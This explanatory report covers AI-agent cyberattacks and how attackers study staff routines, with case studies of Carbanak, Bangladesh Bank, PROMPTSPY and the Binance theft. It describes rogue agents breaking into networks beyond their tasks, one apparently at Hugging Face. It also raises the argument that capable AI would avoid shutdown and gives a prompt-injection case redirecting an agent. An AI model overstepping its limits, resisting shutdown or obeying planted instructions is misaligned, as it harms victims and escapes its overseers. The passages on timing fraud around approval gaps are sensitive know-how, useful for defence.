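# Cyberattacks by hostile or rogue AI systems, and the use of staff habits for social engineering

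## What is the threat, and who could be behind it?

A cyberattack by an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an attack on computers or networks in which the AI, rather than a person, chooses and carries out most of the steps. In one version of the threat, the AI also studies employees' daily habits and uses what it learns to trick someone into granting access that the software alone would have blocked. A state, a firm or a criminal group may direct the attack, or the AI may act without anyone's authority.

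In a hypothetical attack, an AI breaks into the network of a small company that services refrigeration units for several food warehouses. It spends three weeks mostly reading the shared calendar, the job tickets, and the emails between the service desk and the warehouses. It learns that one warehouse manager approves all remote maintenance visits, expects a job number and a technician's name, and usually receives requests on Mondays. On a Monday, it sends her a request with a valid job number and the name of a technician who is on duty. She approves it, as she has approved dozens like it. Her approval gives the AI a connection to the cold-room controllers, and by Wednesday the stock has spoiled.

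The case has five components:

1. An AI takes the steps. It plans the attack and carries it out, where an older tool would have waited for a human attacker's next command.
2. There is a hostile sponsor, or none. Either someone set the AI to attack, or it is a rogue AI: a system that takes harmful actions which none of the people responsible for it authorised, whatever its reason.
3. The attacker knows how the staff work. What counts is the staff process, the usual order in which employees request, check, approve and carry out a task. A list of names and job titles is much less than that.
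4. A person is deceived into helping. Security specialists call this social engineering: deceiving someone into giving access, information or approval. The false story that makes the request seem normal is the pretext, here a routine maintenance visit.
5. Networked equipment suffers harm. The cold-room controllers are operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and refrigeration.

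Real incidents seldom contain all five components, and news reports do not always make clear which ones were present. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland has confirmed its first five cyberattacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. This is good evidence for the first component, but it does not show whether any machinery stopped or any employee was fooled. An intruder can breach a power company's office network without ever reaching its breakers.

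### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a network and the steps that follow, from exploring the network to taking data or causing damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes a sequence of steps from finding a target to carrying out the attacker's aim. Four stages are enough to understand most cases.

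An attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out which of the target's machines face the internet, what software they run and who works there. Much of this information is public. The attacker then gets in, commonly through a stolen password, a deceived employee or a software flaw. The flaws attackers value most are zero-days, which they can use before the software's maker has a fix. Releasing a fix also gives attackers an opening, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and many owners are slow to install the update.

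The first machine an intruder reaches is rarely the one they are after, so they move from it to others on the same network, often with passwords and accounts found along the way. This is called lateral movement. The last stage is theft or damage, in which the intruder copies files out, locks them and demands a ransom, or interferes with equipment. A spy may put this stage off for months and leave behind espionage malware, which is hidden software that records what happens on a machine and sends it to the attacker.

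The stages can repeat. In the warehouse case, the AI first breaks into the service company, and everything it reads there is reconnaissance for a second intrusion, into the warehouse. The manager's approval gives the AI its first access to the warehouse. Even excellent security at the warehouse would have detected nothing until the request arrived.

### AI agents and how much they do alone

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Given the goal, the model writes an action, such as a search or a command. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next action. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or someone stops it. Conventional malware follows instructions its author fixed in advance, so it tends to fail when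 the network differs from what the author expected, whereas an agent can try another approach.

People can take a larger or smaller part in this loop. At one end, the AI only advises. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) gives the example of PentestGPT, which suggests a strategy and writes code for professionals who test a network's defences, and leaves the rest to them. Further along, the AI carries out steps that a person approves, whether that means approving every command or only a few decisions. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of September 2025, the operators approved a summary of the collected data before any of it left the victim's network, according to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods. At the far end, the AI acts without approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes a criminal agent whose instructions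 allowed it to take up to 100,000 malicious actions this way.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer) and treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. A high score on a hacking test is therefore no evidence that attackers leave the system alone with a real network, since a skilled agent may still have to wait for permission at each step. An unattended attack is also no evidence of great skill, because a clumsy agent can be left to run alone too.

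An AI product may also permit more autonomy than the AI used in a particular incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, classifies each incident by the authority the AI exercised, not the maximum its maker advertises. For example, it classifies as semi-autonomous an incident in which Replit's coding agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each, though within a task its user had delegated. The figure of 100,000 actions calls for caution for the same reason, because it is a limit written into the instructions for the attacker's agent. Symantec's researchers captured those instructions with a decoy server, which never ran the attacker's tools.

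Claims about fully autonomous attacks date quickly. In June 2025 *Cybersecurity AI* still listed full autonomy as an aspiration, and in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known real attack that an AI had carried out from start to finish. By 16 November 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) had reported that Google believed it had found one. The evidence was a server its operator had left exposed. *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* (Kumari) explains that the system on the server compared software before and after security updates, worked out which flaws the updates had fixed, and wrote and launched attacks on them. Google inferred from the server's activity that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but that activity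 is weaker evidence of how many of those sites the system broke into or what it did there.

### The possible attackers

States attack to steal secrets and sometimes to cause disruption. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* names governments and corporations as targets of espionage, and essential services as possible targets of disruptive attacks. States also have by far the most to spend. On a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the most capable states can commit up to 1,000 people and $1 billion to a single operation, compared with ten people and $1 million for a crime syndicate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have all used advanced AI agents in their operations.

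States are not always as careful in their attacks as one would expect, given that a spy who is noticed loses access and the government behind the spy may face a diplomatic dispute. Just Security points out that the GTG-1002 operators ran their campaign through Anthropic's commercial software even though this risked exposure. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, and Anthropic did detect them. Presumably the operators thought the model was useful enough to justify the risk, or did not expect anyone to look.

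Criminal groups want money, and AI lowers the cost of their attacks more than it raises their ambition. Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites with just a few instructions* describes a single hacker who gave his agents instructions of fewer than 100 characters each. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who uncovered the campaign, estimated that it used about $5,000 worth of AI, or roughly $50 for each successful breach. At that price, an attacker can afford to fail most of the time. An attacker who tries many targets can also tolerate being noticed by some of them. Google's researchers, quoted in TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, say that current automated tools "trade stealth for velocity". Extortionists eventually have to reveal themselves, but they would prefer to choose when.

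A firm might attack a competitor to get its designs or prices, or sell intrusion as a service. It has more to lose from discovery than a criminal gang does, because it has a known address, customers, and assets that a court can seize. This gives it a reason to work through contractors, whose clients can be hard to identify. There is less public evidence of firms sponsoring AI attacks than of states or criminals doing so.

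A rogue AI has no sponsor, and its aims may have little to do with the victim. It works with whatever accounts, computing power and network connections it already has or manages to obtain. Punishment would not deter it, but discovery could matter, because people who notice the system can shut it down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being shut down.

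Staff at the warehouse might not be able to tell whether a request sent on a Monday came from an intelligence service, an extortionist, a rival or an AI with no sponsor.

### An order to attack, or an attack in pursuit of another task

An agent can act without step-by-step approval and still be following orders. The hacker who typed fewer than 100 characters ordered an attack, and the hours his agents then worked unsupervised do not make them rogue. The situation is different when the people responsible set an agent another task and it breaks into a network while doing it. An agent linked to the developer OpenAI appears to have done this in the summer of 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026) calls that case autonomous but apparently not a targeted criminal attack. *The Agent Incident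 Registry* also separates the two kinds of event, with one category for misuse and another for autonomous action with no adversary.

Some cases are hard to classify as either hostile or rogue. Suppose a company tells an agent to attack a practice network and the agent attacks a real one. Nobody ordered the attack on the real network, so under the definition above the agent is rogue. Or suppose an outsider hides instructions in a web page, and an honest company's agent reads them and attacks the company's own network. The agent belongs to the victim, but the outsider is a hostile sponsor.

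Whether an AI system's attack had a sponsor affects what can be done afterwards. A government can prosecute, sanction or retaliate against a sponsor. If there is no sponsor, the remedy depends on how the people who built and ran the system contain it and how closely they monitor it.

### The forecast of 2018

People expected AI to be used in these ways before the AI agents existed. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) set out what criminals and states might do with AI technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of respondents in a survey at the Black Hat security conference expected one within twelve months.

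Brundage and colleagues' central argument was that AI could reduce the labour that limits attackers. Spear phishing, a deceptive message written for one chosen person or group, works better than mass mailing, but somebody has to research each victim and write each message. Attackers therefore had to choose between reaching many people and deceiving a few of them well. If a machine could do the research and writing, this trade-off would ease. Researchers at the security firm ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tweets to suit each recipient's interests, and recipients clicked on its links at a high rate. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to reduce the labour of finding software flaws too.

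Several of the forecasts have since come true, at least in part:

- On deceptive messages, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists phishing among the activities in which attackers have confirmed uses for AI.
- On the search for flaws, one AI system found 77% of those that the organisers of an American government competition had planted in real software, and Google's case suggests that criminals now automate the search as well.
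- On impersonation, fraudsters use AI-generated video to get through identity checks.
- On the chores of crime, such as correspondence with ransom victims, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, describe a criminal with limited technical skills whose AI agent wrote customised ransom notes in a campaign against 17 organisations.

The timing was less accurate. The five years from 2018 ended in 2023, but the attack that Google calls the first fully automated one came to light in 2026.

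One of the scenarios that Brundage and colleagues invented is close to the warehouse case. An administrator named Jackie manages a security robot. An AI system analyzes her online profile, finds that she likes model trains, and picks an advertisement for a model train sale as bait. The brochure she opens carries malware that steals her password to the robot's controls. The scenario involves deception and a threat to equipment, though a hired freelancer writes the malicious code. But the AI uses only Jackie's hobby and no information about her job, such as who approves what in her office and on which day.

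Brundage and colleagues also considered only deliberate misuse, and left unintended harm to the separate literature on AI safety. Their forecast therefore did not cover an AI that attacks without a sponsor.

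## How does espionage malware learn how a staff works?

By the time Brundage and colleagues imagined an attacker who knew an administrator's hobby, criminals had already learned far more about some of their victims, including how they did their jobs. The best-documented case is Carbanak, a series of bank thefts that the Russian security firm Kaspersky described in February 2015. The thieves recorded bank employees at work, learned each bank's routine, and then stole money in ways that fitted it. They were people using fairly ordinary espionage malware, without AI agents. Their methods show how much an attacker can learn about a staff's procedures from the computers they use.

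### The Carbanak intrusions

In late 2013 a cash machine in Kiev began paying out money at odd times, although nobody had put in a card or touched a button (Sanger and Perlroth, 2015, *Bank Hackers Steal Millions via Malware*). Kaspersky's investigators examined cash machines with this problem in the spring of 2014. They found no malware on the machines but did find it on a computer connected to them, according to Kaspersky's technical report, *Carbanak APT* (2015). That summer they found the same malware at a bank where criminals had got into the online banking system. They searched the bank's computers for the source and found deceptive emails to the staff.

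All the cases Kaspersky observed involved spear phishing. The emails looked like normal banking correspondence, with attachments whose Russian names meant things like "Invitation" or referred to compliance with a federal law. Some came from the accounts of coworkers whose computers the thieves had already taken over, so an employee who checked the sender's address would have seen a real colleague's. Opening the attachment installed the malware through old flaws in Microsoft's office software. Krebs on Security (2015) points out that the thieves relied on organisations that had fallen behind with their updates.

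The malware then looked for specialised banking software, and the thieves continued only if it found some. From then on they did much of the work by hand, exploring the network and moving from machine to machine towards the administrators and the systems that handled money. They usually had access for two to four months, and may have infected many hundreds of computers at a single institution.

The thieves used this time to watch how the banks' staff worked. The malware logged keystrokes and took a screenshot every 20 seconds. It could also send video of the screen, which the thieves compressed heavily so that it uploaded quickly, though the picture was poor. The malware recorded only while the user was active and named each video file after the application in the foreground, such as the email program Outlook, so the thieves could pick out the files that showed how an administrator worked.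 Kaspersky's investigators also found the banks' internal emails, manuals, passwords and encryption keys on the servers that controlled the malware.

### Fraud fitted to each bank's routine

At some banks, the thieves then sent money abroad through SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment instructions. At others, they altered account databases or made cash machines pay out at set times to waiting accomplices.

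One method was to create false transactions in a bank's internal database after the verification process. Suppose a clerk enters a payment, a supervisor compares it with the customer's instruction, and the database then holds it until the bank sends the money. If a thief enters a false payment on the clerk's screen, the supervisor will see it. If the thief adds it to the database after the supervisor's check, it is stored with payments that have already been checked, and nobody has a reason to check it again. To do this, the thief has to know at what point the check takes place, which a recording of the staff at work can show.

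The thieves also avoided alerting customers who checked their balances. Visa's *Carbanak (Anunak) Advanced Persistent Threat* (2015), a warning to banks and merchants, gives the example of an account that holds $1,000. The thieves change the balance to $10,000 and transfer $9,000 out. The customer still sees $1,000 and has no reason to complain, because the stolen money was the bank's.

The thieves impersonated employees who had permission to make the transactions, so they did not need a flaw in the payment systems, and as far as Kaspersky could tell they never exploited one. A system that checks permissions will accept an instruction from an authorised account, whoever is typing. The cash machines contained no malware either, since the thieves operated them with standard testing and control tools. The banks had software to detect fraud, but it concentrated on unusual transactions in customers'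 accounts, and these thieves were working through the bank's internal systems.

The thieves described in American Banker's *Online Bank Robbers Steal Up to $1 Billion, Kaspersky Says* got most of their advantage from knowing how bank staff worked. A bank that replaced its payment software but kept the same people doing the same steps in the same order would have delayed the thieves only until they learned the new screens. The article includes the comment that "it made no difference to the criminals what software the banks were using", which is slightly overstated, because the malware looked for two banking programs by name and could alter payment documents in one of them.

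According to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, the thieves also took between $2.5 million and $10 million from each bank and then abandoned it. Kaspersky suggests that the apparent limit of $10 million may have been the most that the accomplices who moved the money could handle, or that it may have matched what banks set aside for fraud, so that a smaller loss was less likely to prompt a full investigation. If the second explanation is correct, the thieves had studied how banks react to a theft as well as how they make payments.

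### The size of the thefts

According to Kaspersky's technical report, 30 institutions were affected and at least half of them had lost money. One lost about $7.3 million through cash machines, and another lost $10 million through its online banking system. The report cites an estimate from victims and law enforcement agencies that losses totaled "up to" $1 billion.

Press accounts put the number of banks at about 100. Kaspersky's press release, *Great Bank Robbery*, said the criminals had "attempted to attack up to 100" banks and other financial institutions, although its headline said they stole $1 billion from 100 institutions. Visa's warning a month later referred to more than 100 affected institutions. Some of these may have been attacked or infected without losing money, so 100 is not a reliable count of the banks that lost money.

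The $1 billion figure is also uncertain. Fox Business' *How Cyber Criminals Stole up to $1B from Financial Services Companies* reports that Kaspersky had confirmed $300 million in thefts from its clients and expected ongoing investigations and unreported cases to bring the total to $1 billion. *Bank Hackers Steal Millions via Malware* (Dissent, 2015) reproduces a passage in which Sanger and Perlroth called the $1 billion projection impossible to verify. The limit of $10 million per bank is another reason for doubt. Thirty banks could have lost at most $300 million, and a total of $1 billion would take a hundred banks each losing the maximum.

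The method is less in doubt because Kaspersky had the malware, the servers and the recordings. Even if the estimate were several times too high, the case would show the same thing about studying a staff.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 thieves used the SWIFT system of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to order payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The account held much of the bank's foreign reserves. The thieves tried to take nearly $1 billion and got away with about $81 million.

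The main official account is *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. It sets out what the FBI believed it could show, and no court had tested it. Shields traces the group's research on banks in Bangladesh to October 2014. On 29 January 2015 the group emailed 16 addresses at Bangladesh Bank, posing as a job applicant and linking to a CV. The message was generic, and staff at other Bangladeshi banks later received the same text, but at least three computers at Bangladesh Bank tried to download the file. By March the group had hidden software on the network that let it return whenever it wanted. It reached the SWIFT system on 29 January 2016, a year after the emails and six days before the theft.

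Like the Carbanak thieves, the group impersonated employees who had authority to send payment messages. It also knew that after a message went out, the bank's system normally produced a confirmation, on paper or as a file, and kept a record in a database. The group installed malware that interfered with both, so that staff would not notice payments they had not made.

Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), filed against a Philippine bank that received the money, describes the timing of the theft. The working week in Bangladesh runs from Sunday to Thursday. On Thursday 4 February, after the bank had closed, the thieves logged in at about 8.36 p.m. and began sending orders some twenty minutes later. It was still morning in New York, so payments could go through there while the staff in Dhaka were at home. When those staff returned on Sunday, New York was closed for the weekend, and on Monday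 the receiving bank in the Philippines was closed for Chinese New Year. The accounts there had been open since May 2015, each in a false name with a deposit of $500.

The payment descriptions were also plausible. They mentioned consultancy fees, a transit project in Dhaka, a power plant and some bridges, all of which a central bank might pay for on behalf of a government. The thieves could have found these details in earlier payments or in the news.

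The thieves knew the payment routine less well than the calendar. Only one of their 36 orders named an intermediary bank, which the money had to pass through to reach the recipient. The New York Fed rejected the other 35. A Reuters report in Fortune (2016), based on two people with direct knowledge of the events, describes the same sequence. The thieves added the missing details and resent 34 of the orders, and the Fed paid four of them. The order that was complete from the start sent $20 million to Sri Lanka, where a bank returned the money after noticing that the recipient's name contained the word "Fundation" and that the sum was unusually large.

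After a year with access to the network, the thieves still made a basic mistake in almost every order. They lost a fifth of the money they moved because someone at another bank read the recipient's name. They had prepared much better for what the staff in Dhaka would see than for what staff elsewhere would check.

How the Bangladesh Bank thieves learned what they did know is less clear than in the Carbanak case. The bank alleges that they spent the months after March 2015 studying its systems, but only "on information and belief", the phrase American lawyers use for something they cannot yet prove. The Philippine bank, Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), denies the allegations against it. BusinessWorld's *Bangladesh sues RCBC over cyberheist at New York Fed* (2019) reports RCBC's contention that the theft was an inside job. As the defendant, RCBC has an interest in saying so, but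 if an employee did help, some of the knowledge came from that person and not from malware.

### What each kind of record reveals

The two cases give a fair idea of which records are useful to someone studying a staff. The middle column of the table is partly inferred, because neither group of thieves has explained what it learned from each source.

| Record | What an attacker can learn from it | In the two cases |
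|---|---|---|
| Emails and address books | Roles and tone: who asks whom for what, and how they put it | The Carbanak thieves stole internal emails and wrote to staff from coworkers' accounts |
| Keystrokes | Passwords, and what an employee types into each form | The Carbanak malware logged them |
| Screenshots and screen video | The order of approval: which step follows which, and where the check comes | The Carbanak malware took a screenshot every 20 seconds and could send video |
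| Manuals | The official procedure, with any exceptions the bank has written down | Kaspersky found bank manuals on the Carbanak servers |
| Payment messages and their logs | The details a valid payment needs, the usual sums and the usual hours | Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT system kept local copies of messages, and the thieves reached it six days before the theft |
| Calendars, websites and social media | Weekends, holidays, and the names and jobs of staff | The Bangladesh Bank thieves looked up employees online and sent their orders at the start of a weekend |

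A single record seldom reveals a whole staff process. A manual describes what employees are supposed to do, but they may no longer follow all of it. Screen video shows what they do but not why. The emails around a payment may give the reason, and they also show how the people involved write to one another. An attacker impersonating one of them needs to match their style, because a request in the wrong tone can seem odd even when its facts are right.

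The attackers did not need to spy to learn the calendar, since anyone can find out which days are the weekend in Bangladesh. Even a company that protects its internal records carefully will have made public a good deal about when its staff are away.

Exceptions to routine are probably the hardest thing to learn. Two weeks of recordings will show mostly ordinary work, and the attacker may have to wait a long time for a day when the usual approver is ill or a payment is returned. Employees are used to getting odd requests on such days, so these days are valuable to an attacker who needs a pretext. An attacker can sometimes skip the wait by making a mistake and seeing what happens. The Bangladesh Bank thieves did this, presumably by accident, when the New York Fed rejected their orders and they found out what the orders were missing.

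### The work that people did by hand

In both cases the malware collected the material and people had to make sense of it, which was a lot of work. At one screenshot every 20 seconds, a single computer would produce 1,440 in an eight-hour day, and a hundred computers would produce 144,000. Kaspersky does not report how many infected machines the thieves followed closely, but the thieves cannot have looked at everything, and the file names and the gaps in the recording suggest they did not want to. They also had a video player made specially for the recording format.

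Someone then had to watch the recordings. Kaspersky's *The Great Bank Robbery*, a short summary for general readers, explains that the thieves used the keystroke logs alongside the poor-quality video to understand what an employee was doing. The watcher had to match the keystrokes to the video, recognise which of an administrator's many tasks involved money, and work out which steps the bank required and which were one person's habits. This took someone who could read the language the staff used and knew something about banking. Finally, the thieves had to decide where in the routine a false transaction would go unnoticed, and the answer for one bank might be useless at the next.

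The thieves must have done this at several banks at once. Securelist dates the first infections to December 2013, only fourteen months before the report. If the thieves spent two to four months in each of 30 networks, that adds up to 60 to 120 months of access, so on average they would have been inside about four to nine banks at any time. Keeping track of each bank's separate habits is demanding work, and it presumably limited how many banks they could rob.

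Shields reports that one attempt to log in to Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT system used the name of a South American currency exchange business, which had no account there. The same group had also targeted that business, and Shields concludes that someone handling several intrusions at once had probably mixed them up.

### Malware that steals passwords and browser data

Collecting the data, at least, no longer takes a skilled gang. Infostealers are malware that copies saved passwords and other private data from a device and sends them to a criminal. They also copy session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. A thief with a copy of the cookie may be able to enter the account without the password.

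More than 110 million infostealer logs have appeared on underground platforms over the past five years, according to *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026). Each log contains the data taken in one infection, so this is an average of about 60,000 infections a day. Ruellan works for Flare, a company that monitors these platforms and benefits when customers take the problem seriously. The number of people affected may also be lower, because one user can produce several logs. Even if the true figure is much lower, the theft of private data from computers has become very common.

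Infostealers typically get onto a computer because its user wants a program for free, whereas the Carbanak emails exploited a flaw in office software. Ruellan examined 53,896 logs from the summer of 2025 and found that ten brands accounted for about a third of the infections. They included Microsoft and Adobe, whose software people wanted for free, and games such as Grand Theft Auto and Roblox, for which they wanted cheats. Some people followed instructions to switch off their security software first.

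The prominence of games suggests that many of the machines were home computers. Employers are still at risk if employees also use those computers for work, because a browser saves the password for company email in the same place as the password for a game.

A log contains less about a staff process than the Carbanak recordings did. Besides passwords and cookies, it may include the browser history, a list of the files on the machine and a screenshot from the moment of infection. The history can show which payroll or ticketing service an employee uses and at what hours, and file names may hint at the person's job. But the log is a snapshot, so nobody could tell from it the order in which people approve a payment, or what they say to each other when something goes wrong. To learn that, the thief would have to use a stolen password or cookie to read the employee's email.

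Criminals who buy or share these logs, and researchers who study them, have the same difficulty as the Carbanak thieves, but with far more material to get through. Ruellan considers it unrealistic to analyse so many logs by hand, and used a language model to extract what the victim had been trying to download from each log.

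## What does AI add to the study of a staff?

The Carbanak thieves watched staff to learn how they worked. A computer can learn much of the same by counting events in work records, provided the records show when each step took place. Companies already study their own work this way, using a method called process mining, which reconstructs a process from the time-stamped events that software records as people use it. Computer scientists developed the method around 2000. Companies use it mainly to find delays, and auditors use it to find steps that staff have skipped.

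Process mining works on records with a regular format, such as a payment system's log. Language models can also read emails, chats and job tickets, which have no fixed format and are the only record of much of what a staff does.

### Rebuilding a routine from a log

The analysis starts with an event log, a table in which each row records one event. A row needs at least a case (such as a payment number), a step and a time, and most systems also record who took the step. These are the rows for two payments at an imaginary company that requires two approvals for every payment.

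| Payment | Time | Step | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0412 | 12 May, 9.10 | Entered | Clerk |
| 0412 | 12 May, 11.25 | Approved | Supervisor |
| 0412 | 12 May, 14.40 | Approved | Finance manager |
| 0412 | 12 May, 16.00 | Sent | Clerk |
| 0587 | 30 June, 16.05 | Entered | Clerk |
| 0587 | 30 June, 16.20 | Approved | Supervisor |
| 0587 | 30 June, 16.30 | Sent | Clerk |

The software groups the rows by payment and sorts each group by time, which gives the sequence of steps for each payment. It then counts how often each sequence occurs and how often one step directly follows another. With a few hundred payments, it can map how the staff actually carry out the process, including routes that are in no manual. It can also compare each sequence with the official rule and list any that depart from it, which specialists call conformance checking.

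Suppose the log covers 200 payments made between April and June. Of these, 180 had two approvals and 20 had one, so the staff broke the rule for 10% of payments. All 20 went out on 29 and 30 June, the last two days of the quarter. If the company made 25 payments on those two days, the staff skipped the second approval for 80% of them and for none of the other 175. Judging by the dates, the staff seem to be careful until the end of the quarter, when something keeps them from getting the second approval. From the 10% figure alone, an observer might think they are a little careless all the time. An auditor would want to check payments from the end of March as well before calling this a habit.

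An auditor and an intruder would get the same result from this count. The auditor might use it to recommend a deputy approver for the end of the quarter, while the intruder would learn that on certain days a false payment has to get past one person instead of two. Either could do the count with a spreadsheet and would not need a language model.

The log can also be misleading. It shows when someone recorded a step, which may be hours after they took it, and the finance manager may have approved the 20 payments by phone without anyone logging the approval. The auditor can ask her, but the intruder would risk suspicion by asking and so has to guess or look for the answer in other records.

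### Reading emails, chats and tickets

Suppose that on 29 June the supervisor wrote to the clerk that the finance manager was busy closing the accounts, so he should "just push them through" and she would look at them on Wednesday. That message explains all 20 payments. Process mining software cannot use it directly because it has no payment number or named step, and a search for the word "approval" would miss it. A language model can extract the date, the people, the step they are leaving out and the reason, in a form that can be compared with the log.

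The reason may be more useful to an attacker than the count, because the staff here have written down both the exception and the excuse for it. An attacker who blamed the closing of the accounts in a request on 30 June would be repeating what colleagues had been telling each other since the day before.

Language models also make it practical to read everything. If 100 employees each handle 40 emails a day, that is 240,000 emails in 60 working days. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. A model needs far less time, and an attacker can run several copies at once. Models can also read many languages and supply some background on most businesses, so an attacker has less reason than the Carbanak thieves had to limit the number of victims.

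A model also makes mistakes. It may take a joke for an instruction, confuse two employees with the same first name, or fill in a step that nobody took. Few people will check a summary of 240,000 emails against the originals, though someone could check a log of 200 payments in an afternoon. A model can also read only what somebody has written, so it would have found no message if the supervisor had spoken to the clerk in person on 29 June.

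### What attackers have done with AI so far

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who used language models for the early part of this work. Some asked for detailed organisation charts of departments in large companies, especially finance, internal security and human resources, and for information about the companies' relationships with outside firms. They could then write more convincing messages to people with administrative access or sensitive data. One attacker tried to find out the exact make and model of a valuable target's computer, and asked the language model for photographs of the target using it.

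An organisation chart shows who reports to whom, but not who approves a payment on 30 June, so these attackers still had more to learn before they understood a staff process. No attacker in the report's examples used stolen records to work out the order in which a staff does its work.

The report does describe a similar use of AI on software. Criminals had a zero-day that let someone with a valid password skip the second login check on a widely used administration tool, and Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that they used AI to find it. The tool's developer had required the second check but had also written an exception that let the program trust the user without it. Conventional scanners look for crashes and unsafe inputs, so they tend to miss such contradictions, whereas a model can compare what the developer intended with what the exception allows. Finding the 20 payments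 with one approval is much the same task. But Google's researchers add that leading models still struggle with the complicated authorisation rules of large organisations, and a staff's rules are often less tidy than a program's.

PROMPTSPY is malware for Android phones that uses an AI model while it runs. The security firm ESET first identified it, and Google's researchers then examined it further. The malware lists the text and buttons on the screen, with their positions, and sends the list and a goal to one of Google's Gemini models. The model returns an action, such as a tap at a certain point. The malware performs the action and can then repeat the process with the next screen. This lets it work on phones with different menus.

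The first goal that researchers reported for PROMPTSPY was to pin the malware in the phone's list of recent apps, which helped to keep it running. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that this goal is separate from the malware's fixed instructions, so its operators can probably supply others. The group concluded that the operators had designed PROMPTSPY to interpret what a user was doing and act on it, but its report names no victims and describes no case in which the malware followed an employee's work. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY, and knew of no app on its Play store that contained it.

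Still, the technique would suit someone who wanted to study a staff. A text list of what is on a screen is far smaller than the video that the Carbanak thieves had to compress, and nobody has to watch it. A few weeks of timestamped lists from a work phone would be close to an event log. As far as Google's description goes, PROMPTSPY uses the lists only to decide what to tap next.

Attackers have also used AI to sort what they steal, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Sorting files by value is easier than working out a routine from them, because a model can judge each file separately. To find the end-of-quarter exception, a model would have to connect one email with 20 payments.

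### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They had spent months getting to the few employees they needed, and used one of Binance's own AI tools along the way. Most of what the public knows about their method comes from Binance's initial report of 3 November. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* quotes it at length.

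The campaign began in June. An engineer on the team that ran the wallets holding Binance's cryptocurrency was looking for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that Mac users rely on to install other software. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the incident as saying that the attackers had advertised the tampered version so that it appeared above the real one in search results. If so, they may not have chosen this engineer. Anyone who searched for the tool might have clicked on the advertisement, and the attackers could have checked afterwards whom they had caught.

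Binance's security team noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew what his job was and who his colleagues on the wallet team were. This was useful because only a limited number of Binance's engineers had direct access to the wallets, according to the same person. Staff roles are harder to change than passwords, and the engineer was still doing much the same job in October.

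In September the attackers approached a different software engineer through a legitimate job-hunting platform, where his profile mentioned his experience at Binance. Someone posing as a project director messaged him first, and a supposed human resources representative then interviewed him by live video. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) adds that the interviewer shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to win the engineer's trust. The supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist then interviewed him, and the attackers asked him to download a programming exercise onto his work computer. The exercise contained malware, which Binance's security software did not detect.

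This pretext relied on how companies hire programmers, who are used to practical tests, rather than on how Binance's staff worked. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, makes this point in UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. He adds that an employee may be slow to report such an incident because he would have to admit that he was looking for another job on a work device. The Bangladesh Bank thieves had posed as a job applicant, but the Binance attackers posed as an employer, which gave the victim a reason not to tell colleagues who might have warned him.

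On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more machines. One belonged to the wallet engineer from June and the other to a software engineer who also worked on the wallets. On the wallet engineer's machine they found a token, a stored digital pass that let its holder install and run programs on Binance's systems.

Nine days later they logged in to the second engineer's computer with credentials stolen from the first. They installed their own program and reached the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets. A cryptocurrency transfer needs a digital signature made with a secret key. IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports that Binance found no evidence that the keys had leaked. The attackers used the signing service to sign their transfers, much as the Carbanak thieves had used banks' own payment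 systems.

The attackers then moved about 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets between 20.05 and 20.09 UTC, and other currencies followed. They also gave a program under their control permission to act for one of Binance's Ethereum wallets. Binance stopped withdrawals, but this did not protect the Ethereum wallet, because the permission was recorded on the blockchain, outside Binance's withdrawal system. No one person could cancel the permission, because Binance splits control of its keys among several parties so that a single thief cannot use them. This precaution slowed the company's response. Binance revoked the permission at 0.10 UTC, about four hours after the first transfer.

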